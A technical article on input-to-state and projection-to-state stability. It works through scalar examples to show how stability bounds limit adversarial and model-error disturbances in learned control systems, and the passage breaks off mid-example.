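# Input-to-state and projection-to-state stability for bounding adversarial disturbances on learned dynamical systems

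## Disturbed dynamics, learned models and what a stability bound promises

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. If the system has input-to-state stability (ISS), a disturbance of limited size can push it only a limited distance from where it should be, whatever form the disturbance takes. Eduardo Sontag introduced the notion in 1989, and Mironchenko (2024), in an overview of the theory, describes it as the dominant approach to stability in nonlinear control. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019) proposed a variant, projection-to-state stability (PSS), in *A Control Lyapunov Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection to State Stability*. PSS measures the disturbance by its effect on a few numbers computed from the system's state, because the effect on a few numbers is easier to learn from data than the effect on many.

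Input-to-state and projection-to-state stability both apply to systems that include a neural network or some other fitted function. The fitted function always has some error, usually one that nobody can describe exactly, and an adversary may also be trying to make the system fail. A stability bound can cover both the error and the attack, but only under certain conditions. Most of the difficulty is in finding out whether those conditions hold in general or only in the measured runs.

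### State, input and controller

A car crossing bumpy ground toward a target shows the parts of such a system. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use the example in their survey of October 2026. The state x is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines how the system evolves, and for the car it has two entries, position p and velocity v. The control input u is the push from the motor, anywhere from −8 to 8. The dynamics are the equations of motion:

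dp/dt = v

dv/dt = u cos α − g sin α cos α

Here α is the angle of the slope under the car and g the acceleration due to gravity.

An equilibrium is a state that the system never leaves once it is there. On flat ground with the motor off, the car is in equilibrium when it stands still at any position. A feedback controller (in machine learning, a policy) is a rule u = k(x) that sets the input based on the state. A good controller for the car makes standing at the target an equilibrium and brings the car there from other starting points. The system and its controller together form the closed loop.

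### What engineers learn from data, and where an adversary can get in

A learned dynamical system is one in which at least one of three parts is fitted to data: the model, the controller or a certificate. The car's designers do not know the ground, so they fit a model of its profile to noisy height readings. They can also learn the controller, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. Or they can learn a certificate, a function whose behaviour proves something about the closed loop. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a 2022 survey, covers Lyapunov functions, which prove convergence to an equilibrium; barrier functions, which prove that the state stays in a permitted region; and contraction metrics, which prove that trajectories draw closer together.

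An adversary who wants to drive such a system off course has five places to start:

- Forces on the state. Somebody shoves the car or reshapes the ground under it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these attacks on the dynamics from attacks on what the controller observes.
- Actuator commands. The controller asks for a push u and the motor delivers u + a.
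- Measurements. The sensor reports x + e in place of x, and the controller reacts to a state the car is not in. Most existing attacks on reinforcement-learning agents take this route, according to *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025).
- The initial state. The adversary picks where the run begins and need do nothing more.
- Training data. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved that falsified data can lead an engineer to a controller that destabilises the real system, although nobody touches a sensor or an actuator once it is running.

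Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify attacks slightly differently, by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policy. Tampering with rewards during training is much like tampering with training data, since both change what the controller learns. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions attacks that manipulate a policy's parameters directly. These attacks change the controller itself, so a bound computed for the original controller does not apply.

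In a closed loop, the harm can also build up. A small disturbance changes the state, which changes the next command, which in turn changes later states, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect how it reads the next. Limiting the error at each step is therefore not enough, and the system must also be stable to keep errors from accumulating.

### One disturbance for model error and attack

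Write F for the true dynamics and f for the model that the engineer used to design the controller k. Suppose a false reading e, a false command a and an outside force w all act at once. The real system then obeys

dx/dt = F(x, k(x + e) + a) + w.

Add and subtract the model's prediction for the undisturbed case, f(x, k(x)), and the same equation reads

dx/dt = f(x, k(x)) + d, with d = F(x, k(x + e) + a) + w − f(x, k(x)).

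The true dynamics exactly equal the model plus a remainder, the disturbance d. This disturbance is the sum of the model error F(x, k(x)) − f(x, k(x)), the effect of the false reading and the false command, and the force w. Its size is at most the sum of the sizes of these three terms. If F changes by at most L per unit of input, and k by at most M per unit of state, then the false reading and the false command together contribute at most L(M|e| + |a|).

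Taylor and colleagues write the error of an estimated model in this way, as do Schoellig and colleagues, who combine model error and external disturbances in a single term. *Neural-ESO* (2026) presents a robot controller that estimates the total disturbance, partly with a neural network, and uses the estimate to compensate for it. The disturbance in its ISS argument is then the estimation error.

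Suppose the car's designers assume flat ground, so their model is dv/dt = u. The model error is then u(cos α − 1) − g sin α cos α. In the survey's example, the true height of the ground is 0.01 cos(18p), so its slope never exceeds 0.18. With g = 9.81 and a push of at most 8, the error stays below 1.84. An attacker who can add up to 0.5 to the motor command raises this bound to 2.34.

Those figures depend on knowing the steepest slope. A team that had tested the car only near the tops of the bumps would have measured an error close to zero and might have believed it. Adding up the sizes can also overstate the disturbance, because it treats model error as if an adversary had chosen it, while the parts of d may partly cancel.

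### Comparison functions, Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

Stability theory uses a few families of comparison functions to express that one quantity is small if another is small. A class K function is continuous and strictly increasing, and equals zero at zero. If it also grows without limit, it belongs to class K∞. For example, r² is in K∞, while r/(1 + r) is only in K because it stays below 1. A class KL function, such as r·e^(−t), takes a size r and a time t. It is a class K function of r at any fixed t, and it decays to zero as t increases for any fixed r.

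A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like function of the state, zero only at the equilibrium, whose decrease along trajectories proves stability. With the equilibrium at x = 0, the usual requirement is that there are K∞ functions α₁, α₂ and α₃ with

α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|) and dV/dt ≤ −α₃(|x|).

The first condition ties V to the distance from the equilibrium, so V cannot shrink to zero while x stays far from it. The second condition makes V shrink. With both, we can prove that x converges to the equilibrium without solving the equations of motion.

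A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is a function V that some choice of input can always make decrease. Take dx/dt = x + u, where x moves away from zero if u = 0. If V = x², then dV/dt = 2x² + 2xu, and setting u = −2x makes this −2x². So V is a CLF, and choosing u to make V decrease gives a controller.

A sublevel set of V is the set of states where V is at most some value c. A set is forward invariant if trajectories that start inside it never leave. If V decreases everywhere on the edge of a sublevel set, no trajectory can leave the set, so it is forward invariant. Taylor and colleagues state that, under a disturbance d, the set stays forward invariant as long as d is too small to reverse the decrease at the edge.

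### The ISS inequality

A system is input-to-state stable if there are a class KL function β and a class K function γ such that, for every initial state and every bounded disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|d|) for all t ≥ 0,

where sup|d| is the largest size the disturbance reaches. (The definition in Mironchenko also requires that solutions exist for all time.)

The first term is the transient, which depends on the initial state and decays over time. An adversary who picks the initial state can make this term large, but only temporarily. The second term converts the size of the disturbance into a bound on the lasting deviation, so γ is called the gain. When d = 0, the inequality reduces to ordinary convergence to the equilibrium. ISS is equivalent to other properties, including the existence of a suitable Lyapunov function.

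Any linear system that is stable when undisturbed is automatically input-to-state stable, and Sontag gives an explicit bound for it in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*. Some nonlinear systems converge when undisturbed but diverge under a bounded input, as Sontag (2021) points out in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*.

The simplest linear case comes from the controller u = −2x for dx/dt = x + u. Let an adversary add d to the command. The closed loop becomes

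dx/dt = −x + d,

and its solution is x(t) = e^(−t)x(0) plus the integral of e^(−(t−s))d(s) over s from 0 to t. If |d| never exceeds 0.2, that integral is at most 0.2(1 − e^(−t)), which is less than 0.2. Starting from x(0) = 5,

|x(t)| ≤ 5e^(−t) + 0.2.

At t = 3 the bound is 0.249 + 0.2, or 0.449. The adversary's best attack is to hold d at +0.2 throughout, which brings the state to 0.439, only 0.01 below the bound. By t = 10 the transient is nearly zero and the bound is about 0.2.

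If an attacker adds an error e to the sensor reading, the controller applies u = −2(x + e), and the closed loop becomes dx/dt = −x − 2e. A sensor error of 0.1 therefore disturbs the system as much as a command error of 0.2. A controller that reacts more strongly to its readings gives more influence to an attacker who can falsify them.

Model error is harder to handle because it usually depends on the state. Suppose the true system is dx/dt = 1.1x + u, but the engineer's model is dx/dt = x + u. Then d = 0.1x, which is 0.5 at x = 5 and stays within the limit of 0.2 only while |x| ≤ 2. The reasoning seems circular, because the limit applies only if the state stays in that range, and proving that it stays there requires the limit. A forward invariant set resolves this. With V = x² and |d| ≤ 0.2, V decreases wherever |x| > 0.2, including at |x| = 2. A trajectory that starts within |x| ≤ 2 therefore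 stays there, and the limit on d always holds. The argument doesn't apply from x(0) = 5, where d already exceeds the limit, even though this particular loop happens to converge.

With a larger error there is no such set. If the true system is dx/dt = 2.1x + u, the closed loop is dx/dt = 0.1x, and the state grows without bound. The ISS inequality for the model still holds, but it gives no useful bound on the state, because d = 1.1x and so the right-hand side grows with the state.

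### Why the bound holds against an adversary

The definition fixes the functions β and γ first, and the same two functions must then work for every disturbance. The inequality therefore covers an adversary who studies the controller, watches the state and chooses each push in response, or who can even see the future, because the pushes still form one signal d(t), provided that signal stays within the size limit. This is why Taylor and colleagues can let the disturbance depend on time, state and input without changing the form of the bound.

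A statistical guarantee covers typical disturbances. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x + d, if a fair coin sets d to +0.2 or −0.2 every tenth of a time unit, the state typically strays about 0.045 from zero once the effect of the start has worn off. Getting it above 0.19 takes at least fourteen heads in a row, so the chance of finding it there at any given moment is below one in 16,000. An adversary with the same size limit can always push the state above 0.19 by holding d at +0.2. An estimate based only on the typical deviation in the coin-flip runs would therefore understate how far an adversary can push the state by a factor of about four.

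Schoellig and colleagues give a stochastic counterpart of ISS whose bound also has a decaying term plus a gain term. It limits only the average distance from the equilibrium, and it assumes that disturbances are independent from one step to the next and average to zero. A steady push in one direction violates both assumptions. The stochastic version does work for Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so sup|d| is infinite and the ISS inequality gives no finite bound.

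Many learned systems mix the two kinds of guarantee. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) proves forward invariance and incremental ISS, which applies the ISS bound to the distance between two trajectories. Both results hold with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, which is the chance that n independent bounds on the model error all hold if each fails with probability ε. For n = 6 and ε = 0.01, this is about 94 per cent. When the error bounds hold, the guarantee covers every external input in the allowed set, including hostile ones, but there is no guarantee if the bounds are wrong, perhaps because someone poisoned the data used to derive them.

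ISS theory also leaves a gap. Sontag stresses that it concerns whether a gain exists, not what its value is. A proof that a system is ISS therefore shows only that some gain function γ works, and that γ may be enormous. An engineer facing an adversary needs to know γ itself, along with a limit on the disturbance's size that the adversary cannot exceed.

### ISS in current practice

The survey by Schoellig and colleagues covers ten years of work presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, and it treats ISS as a standard way to state robustness when a model comes from finite data. It uses a local, discrete-time version of ISS that is weaker than the textbook one, because the bound holds only near the equilibrium and for disturbances from a bounded set.

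The survey's overview of method families names ISS only as a guarantee for recurrent neural-network models of the dynamics, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. Researchers have found sufficient conditions for ISS in these networks. Gaussian processes, which give a predicted range along with each prediction, mostly come with probabilistic guarantees of staying within constraints. In the car example, the controller that ignored the model's uncertainty broke the speed limit. Keeping a margin of two predicted standard deviations reduced the violations but worsened performance on the task. The authors also show that a badly chosen model can be wrong yet predict little uncertainty where it has no data, which gives an adversary a reason to steer the car there.

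The survey lists "none intrinsic" under guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy without modeling the dynamics. Engineers can add external protection, such as a safety filter that changes an unsafe command as little as possible, but the filter needs its own model or certificate, so model error is again a concern.

Other recent work tries to build ISS in from the start. *Input-to-State Stable Bundle Koopman Neural ODEs for Learning Controlled Dynamics* (2026) includes a stability condition in the training objective rather than checking it afterwards. This pushes the network toward satisfying the condition, but a low penalty at the end of training does not prove that the condition holds everywhere. *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2026) accounts for the unknown disturbance in a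 robustness certificate rather than trying to recover it from the data, since in general many different disturbances fit the same record. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) covers neural controllers that keep changing while the system runs. It proves the full ISS inequality for every bounded disturbance sequence, provided that each update stays within a limit that tightens over time.

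## Sontag's characterisations of input-to-state stability, worked on scalar equations

Proving the ISS inequality directly from its definition would require checking every initial state against every disturbance signal. In the 1990s Sontag and Yuan Wang found several equivalent conditions, some of them much easier to check, and each describes a different limit on an adversary. One can try them out by hand on equations with a single state variable. The true gain of such an equation is usually easy to find too, so one can see how far the bound from a proof exceeds it.

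### Why stabilising the undisturbed system is not enough

Sontag (1989), in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization*, introduced ISS while studying how to factorise the map from a nonlinear system's inputs to its states. The work also led to a theorem on controller design. Sontag illustrates the problem behind it with the system

dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u.

The controller u = −2x/(x² + 1) cancels the awkward factor and leaves dx/dt = −x, which converges from everywhere. If an adversary adds d to the command, the closed loop becomes

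dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d.

With d = 1 the right-hand side is x² − x + 1, which is always positive, and the state reaches infinity in finite time. The state can grow without limit even when the disturbance shrinks to zero. If d(t) = 1/√(2t + 2) and the state starts at √2, the solution is x(t) = √(2t + 2).

Subtracting a further x from the command repairs this. The closed loop is then

dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d,

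and the cubic term outweighs the disturbance. Whenever |x| ≥ |d|, the distance |x| shrinks at a rate of at least |x|, so |x(t)| never exceeds the larger of e^(−t)|x(0)| and sup|d|.

Sontag's theorem generalises this. If the input enters the equations linearly, as u does here, and some smooth controller stabilises the undisturbed system, then another controller makes the system ISS with respect to errors added to the command. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) obtained a similar result for some special nonlinear systems, with controllers that use only part of the state. Sontag's theorem covers attacks on the actuator but not false sensor readings. It also assumes that the actuator can deliver any command the new controller computes. In the example, the command grows in proportion to x, so a motor limited to pushes between −8 and 8 could not deliver it far from the origin.

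### ISS-Lyapunov functions

An ISS-Lyapunov function must decrease even under a disturbance, as long as the state is far enough out. It satisfies the usual α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|), together with a condition that textbooks write in two ways. The implication form is

if |x| ≥ χ(|d|), then dV/dt ≤ −α₃(|x|),

with χ and α₃ in class K. The dissipation form is

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + θ(|d|),

with α in K∞ and θ in K. Here the system drains V at a rate of at least α(|x|), and the adversary can put back at most θ(|d|).

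In *Notions equivalent to input-to-state stability* (1994), Sontag and Wang characterised ISS by dissipativity and by robust stability. The full theorem followed in 1995. In Mironchenko's formulation, a system is ISS if and only if it has an infinitely differentiable ISS-Lyapunov function.

This equivalence is the most useful one for adversarial analysis because its condition doesn't involve time. The condition involves only pairs of numbers (x, d), so the adversary's strategy no longer matters. It must hold at every pair, though, and checking a million sampled pairs doesn't prove that it holds between them. There is also no general method for finding V, although the theorem guarantees that a suitable V exists for any ISS system.

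### From the Lyapunov condition to the bound

*Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2023) uses a short version of the standard argument from the Lyapunov function V to the stability inequality. It combines a forward invariant set with a comparison argument, which bounds a many-dimensional trajectory by the solution of a scalar equation.

Let D = sup|d| and c = α₂(χ(D)). Wherever V(x) ≥ c, the upper bound V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|) gives |x| ≥ χ(D). Since |d| never exceeds D, the implication form applies and V decreases. The sublevel set V ≤ c is therefore forward invariant.

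If the state starts outside, the same upper bound gives |x| ≥ α₂⁻¹(V), so until the state enters the set,

dV/dt ≤ −α₃(α₂⁻¹(V)).

The right-hand side depends only on V, so V stays at or below the solution v of dv/dt = −α₃(α₂⁻¹(v)) that starts from the same value, and v decays to zero.

The lower bound α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) turns both results back into distances. The decaying solution v gives the transient β. Inside the set, |x| is at most α₁⁻¹(c), and this gives the gain:

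γ(r) = α₁⁻¹(α₂(χ(r))).

The state never exceeds the larger of the transient and the gain term, and so never exceeds their sum.

If V is given in dissipation form, χ has to be derived from α and θ. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the share of the decay used to offset the disturbance. Whenever θ(|d|) ≤ λα(|x|), V decreases at a rate of at least (1 − λ)α(|x|), so we can take χ(r) = α⁻¹(θ(r)/λ). This formula requires α to grow without limit. If α levelled off, a large enough θ(|d|) would exceed it at every state, and V might never start to fall.

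### The equation dx/dt = −x³ + d

With V = x²/2, which Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011), in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*, also use for this equation,

dV/dt = −x⁴ + xd ≤ −x⁴ + |x||d|.

Set half of the decay against the disturbance. If |x|³ ≥ 2|d|, then |x||d| ≤ x⁴/2, and dV/dt ≤ −x⁴/2. So χ(r) = (2r)^(1/3). V depends only on |x|, so α₁ and α₂ are the same function, they cancel in the formula for the gain, and γ = χ. The comparison equation is dv/dt = −2v², and solving it completes the bound:

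|x(t)| ≤ max{ |x(0)|/√(1 + x(0)²t), (2 sup|d|)^(1/3) }.

The true gain is somewhat smaller. Under a constant disturbance d, the state comes to rest where x³ = d. Since |x| shrinks whenever |x|³ exceeds |d|, no adversary can hold the state beyond |d|^(1/3). A disturbance of 0.001 can therefore shift the state by 0.1, while the derived bound is 0.126, which is 26 per cent too large.

That looseness matters much less than the cube root. An adversary who pushes with 0.001 moves the state to 0.1, a hundred times the size of the push, but a push of 1,000 moves it only to 10. An engineer who tested this system with a push of 1 would see a shift of 1. If she assumed the response was proportional, she would expect a push of 0.001 to cause a shift of 0.001, which is a hundred times too small.

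Short tests are also misleading, because the restoring force near the origin is so weak that the state takes a long time to settle. If the state starts at zero, a constant input of 0.001 moves it only to 0.01 after ten time units and to about 0.082 after a hundred.

### Asymptotic gain, and how long an adversary can delay recovery

Sontag and Wang (1996), in *New characterizations of input-to-state stability*, proved that ISS is equivalent to several properties that had seemed to be variants of it. One result is that a system is ISS exactly when it meets two requirements. First, the undisturbed system must be globally asymptotically stable, which means that small initial deviations stay small and every trajectory converges to the equilibrium. Second, the system must have an asymptotic gain, a function γ such that the limit superior of |x(t)| (roughly, the largest deviation that keeps recurring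 as time goes on) is at most γ(sup|d|) for every initial state and every disturbance.

An ISS system meets both requirements, as setting d = 0 shows for one and letting t go to infinity shows for the other. The converse is surprising, because an asymptotic gain limits where the state ends up but not how long it takes to get there. The state might settle after ten time units under one disturbance, after a thousand under another, and so on without limit, and then no single β would cover every case. The theorem rules this out. For any range of initial states and any tolerance, there is one time T after which every trajectory is within γ(sup|d|) plus the tolerance, whatever the disturbance. The adversary therefore can't postpone recovery indefinitely, although the theorem gives no value for T.

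Mironchenko describes an even weaker condition, in which the state need only get arbitrarily close to the ball of radius γ(sup|d|) at some time, provided that solutions exist for all time and the system is locally stable. Both results depend on the state being a finite list of numbers. For systems with time delays, researchers have found counterexamples to steps in the proof, so an engineer whose measurements arrive late over a network can't simply assume a common deadline.

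Splitting ISS in this way also suggests an experiment in which one applies a disturbance, waits, and records where the state settles. This measurement gives a lower bound on γ but never an upper bound, because another disturbance of the same size may push the state further.

### The robustness margin

Some disturbances, such as model error or an adversary's reactions to what he sees, depend on the state and have the form d = Δ(t, x). A system is ISS if and only if there is a K∞ function ρ, called the stability margin, such that its state converges to zero from every initial state under any Δ with |Δ(t, x)| ≤ ρ(|x|). Sontag's intuition is that the transient term in the ISS inequality dominates as long as the disturbance is small relative to the state.

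For the cubic equation, ρ(r) = r³/2 is a valid margin, as is λr³ for any λ below 1. If the margin is exactly r³, the adversary can choose Δ = x³, which cancels the restoring force and keeps the state where it is. The margin r³/2 allows a disturbance of up to 500 at |x| = 10, but only 0.0005 at |x| = 0.1.

A margin also shows that the loop dx/dt = −x + d with model error d = 0.1x converges from x(0) = 5, where the invariant-set argument did not apply. This loop has a margin of 0.9r, and the error is within it at every state, so the loop converges to zero from 5 or from 5,000. The same error prevents convergence to zero in the cubic equation, because 0.1|x| is larger than |x|³ near zero. Nonzero solutions of dx/dt = −x³ + 0.1x settle at about ±0.316.

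Engineers also use the margin deliberately. Mironchenko describes Tabuada's 2007 design for a digital controller that takes a new reading only when the old one has become too inaccurate. In the loop dx/dt = −x − 2e, where e is the error in the reading, V = x²/2 gives dV/dt ≤ −x² + 2|x||e|, so V decreases as long as |e| is below |x|/2. If the controller replaces a reading once its error reaches |x|/4, the proof still holds when an attacker falsifies readings by less than another |x|/4.

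### The equation dx/dt = −x + xd

Take dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −2x, and let an adversary cut the motor's output by the fraction d/2. The closed loop is

dx/dt = −x + xd,

with the solution x(t) = x(0)·exp(−t + ∫d), where the integral runs from 0 to t. Without disturbance the state decays like e^(−t). At d = 2 the motor is off and the state grows like e^t, so a bounded disturbance produces an unbounded state and the system is not ISS. It already fails at d = 1, where the state stays wherever it started and no number γ(1) can cover every starting point.

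At d = 0.9 the state still converges to zero. An engineer who tried every constant disturbance up to 0.9 would measure no lasting deviation, and might well conclude that the system was immune to this kind of attack.

The Lyapunov condition fails because the disturbance multiplies the state. With V = x²/2, dV/dt = −x² + x²d, and no function of |d| alone can bound the term x²d. PSS measures the disturbance by x²d and does give a bound for this equation. The margin also fails, because a K∞ function ρ must exceed 2 somewhere, and from there outward the adversary is allowed to use d = 2, which drives the state to infinity.

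### Local and small-disturbance ISS

A system is locally ISS if the inequality holds for initial states and disturbances below certain sizes. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give the example

dx/dt = −x + x² + d,

which satisfies it for |x(0)| < 1/2 and |d| < 1/4. Undisturbed, the equation has a second equilibrium at x = 1, and beyond that point the state runs away. A constant push of 0.2 shifts the state from zero to 0.276, and one of 0.24 shifts it to 0.4. Above 0.25 there is no resting point left and the state diverges from every start.

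Small-disturbance ISS requires the ISS inequality to hold from every admissible initial state, but only when sup|d| stays below some threshold. The equation dx/dt = −x + xd has this property for any threshold below 1. Cui and colleagues prove that small-disturbance ISS is equivalent to a Lyapunov condition in which the size of disturbance under which V is guaranteed to decrease still increases with V, but may level off at the threshold.

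They developed the theory for a learning problem. A training algorithm is itself a dynamical system, whose state is the parameter z of the controller being trained. Ideally z moves down the gradient of a cost J, but the gradient contains an error:

dz/dt = −ηJ′(z) + e,

where η sets the speed. The error usually comes from noisy data or rounding, but Cui and colleagues point out that adversarial attacks on the training of neural networks can also be treated as disturbances of the gradient.

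Cui and colleagues' scalar example is again dx/dt = x + u, now with u = −zx and z > 1. Integrating x² + u² over time gives the cost J(z) = (z² + 1)/(2(z − 1)), so J′(z) = 1/2 − 1/(z − 1)². The optimum is z = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The slope stays below 1/2 for every z, so a steady error of 0.5η or more drives z to infinity. A steady error of 0.4η moves the result to z = 4.16, and one of 0.49η moves it to z = 11. They use the example to correct Sontag's earlier statement that the slope in this type of problem is at least a K∞ function of the excess cost, which would have made training ISS.

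In general, robustness depends on how the size of the gradient compares with the excess loss J − J*, where J* is the minimum. If the gradient's size is at least a K∞ function of the excess, training is ISS. If the lower bound is a K function that levels off, training is small-disturbance ISS. In *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding results for gradient descent in discrete steps, with step sizes of at most 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes.

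### Integral and practical ISS

Integral ISS limits the adversary's total effort instead of his largest push. Angeli, Sontag and Wang, in *Further Equivalences and Semiglobal Versions of Integral Input to State Stability*, write it as

α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫σ(|d(s)|)ds,

with α and σ in K∞ and the integral running from 0 to t. It has a dissipation form as well, in which the decay rate need only be positive away from zero and may fade as |x| grows. This is a useful guarantee against an attacker with a limited budget. Against one who can go on pushing for ever, the integral keeps growing and the bound with it.

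The equation dx/dt = −x + xd is integral ISS. If d = 2 for three time units, the state grows by a factor of about 20, and once the attack stops it decays to zero. A less obvious example, also in Cui and colleagues (2023), is

dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) + d.

The restoring force is weak far from the origin. Starting from zero, a constant push of 0.1 moves the state to about 0.101, but from any start beyond about 9.9 the same push drives it to infinity. With a push of 0.01, the critical starting point is near 100. However small the constant push, the state diverges from some starting points, so this equation, though integral ISS, is not small-disturbance ISS. A test that always began near the equilibrium would miss this divergence.

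Sontag gives the example of a robot arm that both rotates and extends, under a standard tracking controller. Certain bounded reference signals cause a resonance that makes the motion unbounded, so the controlled arm is not ISS. It is still integral ISS, which reflects that many other signals do not have this effect.

Angeli and colleagues prove that if, for every M, some integral ISS estimate holds for initial states and disturbances up to size M, then a single estimate holds globally. They also give a counterexample to the same statement for ISS when the range of initial states varies. An engineer can therefore verify ISS estimates on larger and larger ranges of initial states for a system that isn't ISS.

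Practical ISS adds a constant ε to the right-hand side of the ISS inequality. It suits learned models because their fitting error usually remains when the outside disturbance vanishes. The constant can be much larger than this error. In the cubic equation, a fitting error of 0.001 requires an ε of at least 0.1.

### Incremental ISS

For trajectories x and y of one system under disturbances d₁ and d₂, incremental ISS requires

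|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − y(0)|, t) + γ(sup|d₁ − d₂|).

Incremental stability is the relevant property for bounding how far an attack moves a trajectory from its undisturbed path, and some neural networks have it by construction. *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012) characterises it using Lyapunov functions of pairs of states, and gives the existence of a contraction metric as a sufficient condition.

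If zero is an equilibrium, incremental ISS implies ISS, since y can be the trajectory that stays at zero. The converse fails. Consider

dx/dt = −x³ + 3x² − 2.5x + d.

This equation is ISS because its solutions converge to zero without a disturbance and the cubic term dominates when |x| is large. Under a constant disturbance d = 0.5, it has stable resting points at 0.293 and 1.707 and an unstable one at 1. Trajectories that start at 0.99 and 1.01 therefore end up 1.41 apart, even though they receive the same disturbance.

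The cubic equation dx/dt = −x³ + d is incrementally ISS, with a gain of (4r)^(1/3) for the distance between two solutions whose disturbances differ by r. This is larger than the gain of r^(1/3) for the distance of one solution from zero. The worst case occurs when the disturbances push one solution up and the other down.

### Loose gains and Grüne's dynamical version

The share λ is one of several reasons a derived gain usually exceeds the true one. In the cubic equation the derived gain is (r/λ)^(1/3), so a disturbance of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.126 for λ = 1/2 and 0.110 for λ = 3/4. As λ approaches 1, the bound approaches the true value of 0.1, but the guaranteed decay rate (1 − λ)x⁴ approaches zero.

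The way one splits the terms matters as well. Young's inequality, a standard bound on products, gives |x||d| ≤ x⁴/4 + (3/4)|d|^(4/3), and therefore

dV/dt ≤ −(3/4)x⁴ + (3/4)|d|^(4/3).

With λ = 1/2 the bound is now 0.119, from the same V.

The largest losses often come from the shape of V. If V = x₁² + 100x₂², then at distance r from the origin V can be anything from r² to 100r², and the factor α₁⁻¹(α₂(·)) multiplies χ by 10. The sublevel sets of this V are long, thin ellipses, while the ISS inequality uses the Euclidean norm, whose level sets are circles. The sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function fitted to data need not be close to circular either.

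Loose gains can turn a provable system into an unprovable one. Grüne (2002), in *Input-to-state dynamical stability and its Lyapunov function characterization*, couples two equations so that each disturbs the other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂³/2

dx₂/dt = −x₂³ + x₁

Small-gain theorems prove that such a loop is stable if a disturbance is no larger after one trip round it. With a share λ in both equations, the gains are r³/(2λ) and (r/λ)^(1/3), so one trip turns r into r/(2λ²). Grüne uses λ = 3/4, which gives 8r/9, and the proof succeeds. With λ = 1/2, the result would be 2r and the proof would fail, although the system is the same.

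Grüne's main complaint about ISS is different. The inequality contains the largest disturbance over all time, so it gives no explicit rate at which the state recovers once an attack fades. His input-to-state dynamical stability (ISDS) treats each past push as if it had been a new initial deviation of size γ(|d(τ)|), which has been decaying ever since:

|x(t)| ≤ max{ μ(σ(|x(0)|), t), sup over τ ≤ t of μ(γ(|d(τ)|), t − τ) }.

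μ is a class KL function and a one-dimensional dynamical system, so decaying for time t and then for time s is the same as decaying for time t + s. The K∞ function σ allows for overshoot from the initial state.

ISDS and ISS are equivalent, and any ISS gain carries over to ISDS with an arbitrarily small increase. The advantage of ISDS is quantitative. Grüne proves that every ISDS system has a Lyapunov function, possibly discontinuous, that represents μ, σ and γ exactly, and that Lyapunov functions smooth away from the origin can approximate them arbitrarily closely. A badly chosen V still gives a loose gain, but a better choice of V can always tighten it.

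For the cubic equation, Grüne takes V = |x| and λ = 3/4, which gives γ(r) = (4r/3)^(1/3) and μ(r, t) = r/√(1 + r²t/2). Suppose an adversary applies a disturbance of 0.001 for a long time and then stops. A thousand time units later, the state is at about 0.022. The ISDS bound has fallen from 0.110 to 0.041, while the ISS bound with the same gain is still 0.110.

ISDS also makes the stability margin explicit, which is difficult with ISS alone. Let k₀ be a fixed allowance, and suppose the disturbance never exceeds the larger of γ⁻¹(|x|) and k₀. Grüne proves that the state then stays within the larger of its decaying transient and γ(k₀). For the cubic equation, γ⁻¹(r) = 3r³/4. With k₀ = 0.001, a learned model of this equation may be wrong by 0.001 near the origin and by up to 750 at |x| = 10, and the state still ends up within 0.110 of zero.

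## Projection-to-state stability and the comparison argument of Taylor and co-authors

The equation dx/dt = −x + xd is not ISS because the effect of the disturbance d depends on the state x as well as on the size of d. Learned models have the same difficulty, since their error usually varies with the state. Taylor and colleagues dealt with it by measuring the disturbance through its effect on the rate of change of the Lyapunov function. A disturbance measured this way always gives a bound on the state, and the proof is short. But the proof doesn't bound the measured disturbance itself, and finding that bound takes most of the work.

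### Why measure the disturbance through V

Consider a robot with 20 state variables and six motors, whose equations of motion are dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. If the engineer is unsure of both f and g, the model error consists of 140 unknown functions, 20 for f and 120 for g. A controller based on a CLF, however, uses the model only to predict the single number dV/dt. The error in that prediction involves seven unknown functions, one for each motor and one for the part of dV/dt that does not depend on the motors.

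Robust versions of CLFs already existed in 2019, but their analyses used the full equations of motion, which Taylor and colleagues considered burdensome for learning. In the speaker notes for their talk that December, they wrote that they wanted a bound on the state in terms of the disturbance in dV/dt. The work later became part of Taylor's doctoral thesis, *Robust Safety-Critical Control* (2023), which relates the error that remains after learning to the resulting loss of stability.

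Projection reduces the number of functions to learn to seven, but each one depends on all 20 state variables, so the training data must still cover the 20-dimensional state space.

Measuring through V also ignores errors that do no harm. Suppose the model is dx/dt = −x in two dimensions, and the true system also rotates:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂d

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₁d

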